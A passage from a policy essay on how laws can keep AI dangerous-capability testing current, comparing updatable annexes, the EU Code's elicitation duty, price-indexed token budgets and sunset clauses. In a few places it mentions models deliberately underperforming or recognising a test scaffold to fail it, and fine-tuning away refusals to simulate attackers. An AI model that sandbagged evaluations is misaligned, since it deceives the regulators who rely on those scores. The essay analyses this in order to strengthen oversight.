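The reform kept most references dated. In the annex to its draft, the European Commission gave the year of every OECD method, so a new edition still needs a new regulation. It left the year off a few entries, including ISO 13318, a standard for measuring particle size, and the United Nations manual of tests for dangerous goods. REACH also lets companies use other international methods that the Commission or the European Chemicals Agency has recognised as appropriate.

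Scientists have to validate a new method before it can be listed, and regulators have to trust it. *Towards non-animal testing in European regulatory toxicology* identifies slow validation and low acceptance by regulators as obstacles in their own right. According to the Parliament's 2008 resolution, developing an OECD method generally takes at least three years. Regulators could not wait for that kind of international agreement on AI tests, so an AI annex would have to rely on evidence that is quicker to produce.

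### A specimen annex for hacking tests

A law using such an annex might contain this clause: "The developer shall find out what a criminal group with $100,000 could get the model to do, using the methods in the current edition of the Annex or others that it proves to be at least as effective." A developer that uses a better method can then pass in full, which it can't do under the Chinese standard. The reference to the annex is undated, but the regulator writes each edition itself and publishes it before it applies.

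The figures below are illustrative and cover only hacking. Other subjects would need their own entries, because extra tokens help much less in some of them.

| Entry | First edition | Evidence needed for a change | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 200 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning. The tester also reports the score at 100 million. | On two recent models, the score at the limit is at least three points above the score at half the limit. | 30 days |
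| Attempts | Ten independent attempts at each task. The tester reports the average and the share of tasks solved at least once. | On three recent models, dividing the same total tokens differently solves at least five points more of the tasks. | 30 days |
| Accepted scaffolds | The regulator's scaffold, version 1, or any other that scores at least as well on its practice tasks. Each must keep the model's reasoning between steps and condense long histories. | Another scaffold raises the same model's score by at least ten points on 70 tasks, with ten attempts at each. | 60 days |
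| Fine-tuning budget | $50,000 of computation after removing refusals, for any model that outsiders can fine-tune. | A new method gains at least five points for the same money, or criminal groups turn out to spend more. | 90 days |

A test under way when a new edition takes effect may finish under the old one, and a pass under the old edition expires six months later. The regulator must publish a new edition every six months, or publish the results that led it to keep the old figures.

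The token budget is four times the 50 million that AISI allowed on its shorter hacking tasks, where every model was still improving when it reached the limit. At the same cost per token, each attempt would average about $40, and ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $28,000. Ten attempts is a compromise, because a tester who makes ten will usually miss an attack that works 2% of the time, and a group with $50,000 left after fine-tuning could afford 1,250 attempts at a single target. Raising the number to 100 for a few of the most worrying tasks would be reasonable.

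The scaffold entry demands many runs because two scaffolds can easily differ by luck. If each succeeds about half the time, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them, with 70 tasks and ten attempts at each, is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 700) ≈ 0.052

or about five points. With one attempt at each task it would be about 17 points, and a ten-point gain would prove little. (The formula treats attempts as independent and says nothing about other tasks, where the gain may differ.) The token entry can use a smaller threshold because both scores come from the same runs.

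How far the annex falls behind depends on two periods. Let d be the months between measuring what attackers can afford and applying a figure based on it, and r the months until the next edition applies. Just before that next edition, with fourfold annual growth, the outsider's budget exceeds the measured one by a factor of

4^((d + r)/12)

If d is three months and r is six, the factor is about 2.8, which is within the first edition's fourfold margin. If the delays are 18 and 15 months, like those in the chemicals annex, the factor is about 45. Separating the figures from the law therefore helps only if the regulator works much faster than the Commission has on chemicals.

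### Who could maintain the annex

Of the likely candidates, AISI has published the most useful material. Its elicitation protocol describes how to develop and compare methods, and it has reported results from hacking tests at several token budgets. It also maintains Inspect, free software for running AI tests, which could supply the reference scaffold. But AISI can't require developers to use its methods. An EU or American law could adopt a specific edition of them by dated reference. An undated reference would be harder to defend, because it would let British officials change the duties of companies in other countries.

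CAISI has tested models jointly with AISI, and NIST has issued draft guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse advanced models. CAISI could learn from colleagues at NIST who have maintained lists of approved algorithms for 25 years. Its main disadvantages are the rules on incorporation by reference and the lack of a federal law requiring developers to test.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position, because of Article 55, but has published the least about test methods. Under the Code of Practice, developers should match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, but the Code sets no figure. The AI Office could publish an annex as guidance without new legislation. Developers could legally ignore it, though they would have to explain why their own tests were good enough. A binding version would probably need an implementing act or an amendment to the AI Act.

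The AI Office would also need people to do the measuring. Until it has them, it would do better to adopt figures from a laboratory such as AISI, after checking them on a few models, than to produce its own.

### Comparing results across editions

If the regulator raises the token budget in the annex from 50 million to 200 million, a higher score may be due to the larger budget, a more capable model or both. Every published score should therefore include the edition number of the annex, and when the regulator changes a figure, it should test a few models under both the old and new editions.

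When only the token budget changes, one run can often produce both scores. The records of a run with 200 million tokens show whether the model had already succeeded at 50 million, much as *Beyond Success Rate* applied a cost cap to finished runs. This method is imperfect if the scaffold gives the model its token limit, since a model with more tokens may work differently from the start. A new scaffold needs separate runs, which cost more. The regulator can also keep testing at one old setting to track the trend, as AISI does.

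### Moving targets

Developers could fairly complain if the regulator changed a test partway through testing. The notice periods and the rule on tests already under way address most of this problem. Fixed publication dates would also help, because a company can plan for a change every January and July even without knowing what it will be.

Frequent changes would still be harder for small developers than for large ones. Small developers may have no one assigned to read each edition, and a new scaffold can take weeks to set up. The regulator could offer to run the required scaffold for them, but it would have to do so without long waits. Alternatively, it could change scaffolds less often than token budgets.

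### Who gets onto the list

Large developers have the most test results and the most staff to argue over them, so they could easily influence which methods the annex lists. They might propose scaffolds that make their own products look good or, more likely for a test of dangerous capabilities, oppose any method that raises scores. A commercial scaffold can also suit one company's models better than another's, so naming it in the annex would make the test stricter for some developers than for others.

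The best protection is to let anyone propose a change and have the regulator repeat the experiment. A university team that met the ten-point test would then have as strong a claim as OpenAI, provided it could get access to the models. The reform of the chemicals annex is somewhat encouraging, because a campaign group with nothing to sell helped bring it about. But the final regulation came almost five years after the Ombudsman opened the case in April 2018. An AI annex would need to require the regulator to answer proposals by a deadline, perhaps 60 days, and to publish its reasons for refusing any.

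### Training to a published test

Publishing test methods does little harm in the other two systems. NIST wants companies to build their products around approved algorithms, and a chemical has the same effect on skin cells whether or not its maker has read the test method. But an AI developer that expects a particular dangerous-capability test can train a model to fail it.

The regulator should therefore keep the test tasks secret, leave them out of the annex and replace them regularly. It can still publish the token budget, the number of attempts, the scaffold and a set of practice tasks in the annex. If a developer improves its model's performance in the published scaffold, that only makes the test more informative.

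Even if the tasks are secret, a model could recognise the test from the regulator's scaffold and fail it. The regulator should sometimes rerun the tasks in an unpublished scaffold and investigate any model that does much better there. It would have to do this on its own computers or under close supervision, because a developer that ran the tasks itself would see them.

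## Requirements that adjust themselves, and the remedies compared

Lawmakers can also write a testing requirement whose content changes without amendment. They can refer to current practice, describe an attacker for testers to match, have testers keep raising the budget until the score levels off, or tie the budget to a price. This avoids the delay of an amendment, but someone still has to work out what the requirement means each time a test is run.

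### The EU's elicitation duty

The most developed example is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. It defines model elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so that testers can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained". Companies that sign the Code promise elicitation that is at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A company could therefore fall short even if it tests as well as its competent rivals.

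Testers must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives them by doing badly on purpose. The Code suggests adapting the computation, scaffold and tools, and fine-tuning the model, but it fixes no amounts. Instead, testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario and the way people are likely to use the model, including scaffolds planned for it or already in use with similar models.

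The duty to match expected use would have caught the problem with the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. OpenAI was already using the missing memory features in its own products, so a tester bound by the Code would have needed equivalent ones. In the invented example, an outsider can afford 10 million tokens at first, and that number grows fourfold a year. The duty to match misuse actors would require a tester to use 10 million tokens on the first day and 40 million a year later, with no change to its wording.

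The drafters had also worked with key performance indicators (KPIs), measures of whether a company has kept a commitment. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) left them out, stated that none were expected in the final version and tightened the reporting duties instead. KPIs are not always numbers, so their omission doesn't show that anyone had proposed a token budget and abandoned it.

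The draft's principles suggest a reason for the change. The drafters wanted to avoid unnecessary proxies, which companies might circumvent, and to refer to "dynamic sources of information" such as incident databases, consensus standards and guidance from the AI Office. But they also wanted companies to understand clearly how to comply, and leaving out the KPIs probably made the Code less clear about that.

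The Code kept a few figures. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and companies must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. Like the numbers Anthropic kept in its own policy, these figures concern time and procedure.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that the AI Act makes evaluation a legal duty without defining it technically, which leaves companies to define it while the practice is still contested. The Code narrows that freedom only a little, because the developer writes the risk scenarios and so strongly influences which misuse actors its testers must match. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (2025), points out that developers also decide how much risk is acceptable, although they must do so in advance. A developer could write a scenario with an amateur attacker, test only at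 that level and claim to have complied, unless the AI Office challenged the scenario.

Developers can also rely on old results when they compare models. The Code relaxes some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that scores no higher on light benchmarks than a "safe reference model". A model that was on sale before the Code's publication can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If someone later finds a scaffold that makes the reference model dangerous, the new model probably has the same problem, but the original comparison won't reveal it. Once the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment. In the invented example, the outsider's budget doubles in that time.

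### Which attacker to match

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, favour the similar test mentioned earlier, which measures what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. This test is more lenient than looking for the model's absolute limit, which suits developers, but testers could also finish it.

A legislature could itself describe the actor, so that developers cannot choose a weak one. It could borrow the description in the Code's rules on protecting models from theft, which define a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. Because these figures describe people and money, the number of tokens the attackers could buy rises as tokens get cheaper, even if the figures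 stay fixed.

Even this description leaves the tester many choices. If the ten people cost €10,000 a month each for six months, €400,000 remains for computation. At the cost per token of AISI's hacking runs, and counting a euro as a dollar, that would buy 10,000 attempts of 200 million tokens each, or 100 attempts of 20 billion. No tester would spend that much on every task, so the attack has to be scaled down. Two careful testers could do this in different ways and report very different scores for the same model.

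The description can also go out of date. Criminal groups may become richer, or a published scaffold may let two people do the work of ten. Goemans and colleagues accept that, even with a standard that adapts, developers might not be able to anticipate everything users could get out of a model. They therefore propose that developers watch leaderboards, GitHub and social media for new techniques, and retest released models when they appear. This would have picked up most of the scaffolds discussed so far, because their makers published them, but it would miss one that a criminal group kept secret.

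They also want better forecasts of how much capability testers are missing. Forecasting looks more promising for extra computation, where researchers have found fairly regular relationships, than for scaffolds. A regulator could use such forecasts to set a token budget a year ahead, but Goemans and colleagues think it is still difficult to base safety decisions on them.

### Raising the budget until the score levels off

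A rule could require testers to keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than three points. Wei and colleagues suggested a version of this. The rule finds a separate budget for each model, but it can end the doubling too soon.

No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a tester counted only completed attacks and doubled the budget from 5 million tokens to 10 million, both scores would be 0% and the tester would stop. Counting how many steps the model completed would make the tester less likely to stop too early.

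Chance can also end the test early. Suppose each doubling really adds 8 points, and the tester runs 70 tasks once at each budget. A measured gain below three points means at most two extra successes in 70 runs, which would happen about 7% of the time. Over the four doublings from 10 million to 160 million tokens, the chance of stopping too soon at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.074)^4 ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. With ten independent attempts at each task, this risk almost disappears.

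Incentives are harder to fix. A score usually levels off sooner in a poor scaffold, so a developer that wants a low score and low testing costs has two reasons to use a poor scaffold. The rule would need a separate check on the scaffold, such as a comparison with one that the regulator maintains.

The opposite problem is a score that keeps rising. If every doubling of the token budget added 8 points, a model that scored 30% with 10 million tokens would need about 4.3 billion per attempt to reach 100%. At AISI's cost per token, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $600,000. A leading developer could pay that, but a university checking its results probably couldn't. Lawmakers might add a maximum budget, but they would have to keep that fixed figure up to date too.

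### Tying the budget to a price

A rule could instead give each attempt "as many tokens as $40 buys on the day of the test". If the price per token halved, the token budget would double without a vote.

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose "automatability triggers", under which a law on AI takes effect only when software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In their sample clause, the Secretary of Commerce must first find that an automated system can identify which models the law covers. The system may cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each. They admit that the law could start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before a cheap enough system does, and that the savings would be hard to measure.

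An indexed token budget would apply from the first day, so it could not start too late in this way, but measuring prices would still be a problem. If the rule used the tested model's own price, a developer that charged four times as much would have to provide only a quarter of the tokens. The most expensive models, which would get the fewest tokens, are often the newest and most capable, and those tend to make the best use of a large budget. A model that is not yet on sale has no price. An average across several companies' models would be harder to manipulate, but someone would have to maintain it.

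A price index also leaves out improvements in software, which account for part of the outsider's fourfold yearly growth in the invented example. Suppose that each year prices halve and better software doubles what he can do with each token. After three years, the indexed budget has grown eightfold, while his effective budget has grown 64-fold. The required budget is then too small by a factor of 8, which is much better than the factor of 64 without indexing but still a serious gap.

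### The case for a fixed figure

Schuett and colleagues prefer broad principles for now, but they see advantages in specific rules besides certainty and cheap enforcement. A specific rule formally treats every company the same, and if it fails, the policymakers who wrote it are responsible. A broad principle shifts some of that responsibility to the companies, which may leave nobody clearly accountable, and it gives the regulator more room to be arbitrary or biased.

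Equal treatment is especially important for capability tests because people compare the scores. Suppose two developers have identical models in month 24 of the invented example, under a law that requires "state-of-the-art" testing and sets the danger line at 50%. One decides that 10 million tokens is enough to meet that standard and reports 30%. The other uses 160 million and reports 62%. Only the less careful developer is then allowed to sell its model. If the law instead fixed the budget at 10 million tokens, both scores would be misleading, but neither developer would gain by testing worse than the other.

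A numerical requirement is also easier to enforce against a powerful company. A regulator with a few specialists can count tokens, but it may struggle to win an argument about the forefront of research with a company that employs hundreds of researchers. Journalists, academics and rival companies can also check compliance with a number if the developer publishes its records.

The best reply to the argument for a fixed figure is that developers can run two tests, one at a fixed setting so that people can compare models, and one that matches a realistic attacker. Two tests cost more than one. They also protect a careful developer only if the regulator makes sure that everyone takes the second test seriously, so the argument for a fixed figure is strongest where the regulator is weak.

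### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett and colleagues propose that lawmakers start with broad principles, and that the requirements become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators learn more. Lawmakers would have regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply the principles, and would urgently build up the regulator's own expertise. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

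The proposal assumes that regulators can judge a company's methods more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible for elicitation, because a regulator can prove that a test was too weak by finding one method that gets a clearly higher score. But the regulator needs access to the model and people who can run the experiment. Without both, starting with principles would largely leave developers to regulate themselves.

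Schuett and colleagues say a more rules-heavy approach might be better if policymakers could write adequate safety measures into rules, if people outside the leading companies could innovate about as well as those inside, and if legal certainty were a key aim. In 2024 they thought these conditions did not hold. For elicitation, the conditions now partly hold. Turtayev and colleagues, Wei and colleagues and AISI have all found large gains on models they did not develop, although outsiders still need permission to fine-tune a closed model. Policymakers could already require some steps, such as removing refusals and preserving the model's reasoning. Legal certainty matters more in a law that can ban a product than in a voluntary code.

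However, agreement among experts does not make a number stable. Testers might agree completely on how to find the right token budget while that budget quadrupled every year. Lawmakers who waited for it to settle might never act, and those who enacted the first agreed number would have a fixed mandate. It would be safer to begin with rules on procedure, such as requirements to publish all the settings and report the score at both the limit and half the limit. Schuett and colleagues agree that lawmakers can already specify what information developers must report.

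Regulation can also become less specific over time. Schuett and colleagues describe how American nuclear regulators started with detailed rules, then moved towards principles from the 1990s. The rules had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island, and critics also considered them too burdensome. Nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, initially knew more than the industry did. If even they had to move away from detailed rules, lawmakers who add rules on elicitation should make them easy to remove.

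### How far behind each remedy can fall

The formula for the annex also works for the other remedies that update a figure. Suppose a new figure takes effect every R months, and L months pass between gathering the evidence for a figure and applying it. Just before the next update, the evidence is R + L months old. If the outsider's budget grows by a factor of g each year, the rule's budget is then too small by a factor of

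g^((R + L)/12)

All the inputs in the next table are assumptions. It also assumes that each new figure was exactly right, with no safety margin, when the regulator or legislature gathered its evidence. The last three columns show how many times too small the required budget can become if the outsider's budget grows twofold, fourfold or tenfold a year.

| Remedy | Assumed timing | Age of evidence | Twofold | Fourfold | Tenfold |
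|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | The figure stays for 36 months | 36 months | 8 | 64 | 1,000 |
| Two-year sunset | A new figure every 24 months, after 12 months of drafting | 36 months | 8 | 64 | 1,000 |
| Delegated act | A new figure every 12 months, taking 12 months | 24 months | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| Updatable annex | A new figure every 3 months, taking 3 months | 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| State-of-the-art standard | Testers adopt new methods 3 months late | 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
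| Budget tied to price | Prices halve each year, with no other change for 36 months | 36 months | 1 | 8 | 125 |

At its worst, the two-year sunset is no better than leaving the figure alone for three years, because the evidence is already a year old when the new figure takes effect. But each renewal narrows the gap, which would otherwise keep growing.

How quickly the institution acts matters more than the legal form. With fourfold growth, the Commission's delays over its computing threshold and its list of chemical tests would each leave a token budget about 45 times too small. That is much closer to the first row of the table than to the row for the annex.

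A safety margin helps, but how long it lasts depends on the growth rate. If lawmakers set the budget m times higher than the evidence requires, it stays adequate for

12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months

after they gathered the evidence. A fourfold margin lasts 24 months with twofold growth, 12 months with fourfold growth and about 7 months with tenfold growth. A yearly delegated act would therefore be good enough in the slow case but far too slow in the fast one.

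The table covers only the requirement, but test results also go out of date. If developers retest a model only once a year, the budget used in its last passed test can fall short by another factor of g. With fourfold growth, the annex's shortfall rises from 2 to 8, and the state-of-the-art standard's from 1.4 to almost 6. Updating an annex every three months would be partly wasted unless developers also retested more often.

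The effect on the score depends on how much the model gains from each doubling of the budget. If every doubling adds 8 points, a budget that is 64 times too small misses 48 points, one that is 16 times too small misses 32, and one that is half the right size misses 8. If the first missed doubling adds 8 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the same budgets miss about 16, 15 and 8 points. In that case the delegated act is hardly better than the sunset, and even the quarterly annex can miss half as many points as the sunset does.

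Scaffolds don't improve at a steady rate, so the delay in months is a better measure for them. If someone publishes a much better scaffold just after the regulator has gathered its evidence, the rule may not require testers to use it for 6 months under this annex, 24 under the delegated act and 36 under the sunset.

### Accountability and the risk of weakening

The faster remedies generally leave more of the decision to officials or developers, and each can weaken in its own way.

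| Remedy | Who answers for the requirement | Certainty for developers | Can people compare results? | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed figure in a statute | The legislature | High | Yes | Nobody raises the figure |
| Sunset clause | The legislature, at each renewal | High until renewal approaches | Within each term | The rule lapses, or legislators renew the old figure |
| Delegated amendment | The regulator, with a legislative veto | Fairly high | Between amendments | The regulator delays or lowers the figure |
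| Updatable annex | The regulator | Moderate, with fixed publication dates | Within each edition | Developers win many small concessions |
| State-of-the-art or actor-based standard | The developer first, then the regulator or a court | Low | Only with full disclosure of the settings | The developer chooses a weak attacker or method |
| Testing until the score levels off | The developer, under a set procedure | Clear procedure, uncertain cost | Partly | A poor scaffold makes the score level off early |
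| Budget tied to price | The legislature, for the formula | Fairly high | If tests use the same price and date | A high price reduces the required tokens |

Everyone can see when a regulator lowers a published figure, and can ask why, but a developer can weaken its reading of "state of the art" without any change to the law. The Code offers some protection, because companies must give the AI Office their safety frameworks and explain every update in a changelog. But CSET notes that they have to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances. So outsiders may never find out that a company has started testing less thoroughly.

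Signing the Code also has legal benefits, which CSET describes as a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The stronger the protection in practice, the more a company gains from a weak interpretation that nobody challenges.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by combining a standard with a minimum in an annex and requiring developers to meet whichever is stricter. In the earlier example of two developers with identical models, the careless one tested with 10 million tokens in month 24, when the outsider could afford 160 million. If a quarterly annex set the minimum at half the right amount, or 80 million tokens, the careless developer would have to report 54% instead of 30%, and its model would fail, as the careful developer's did at 62%.
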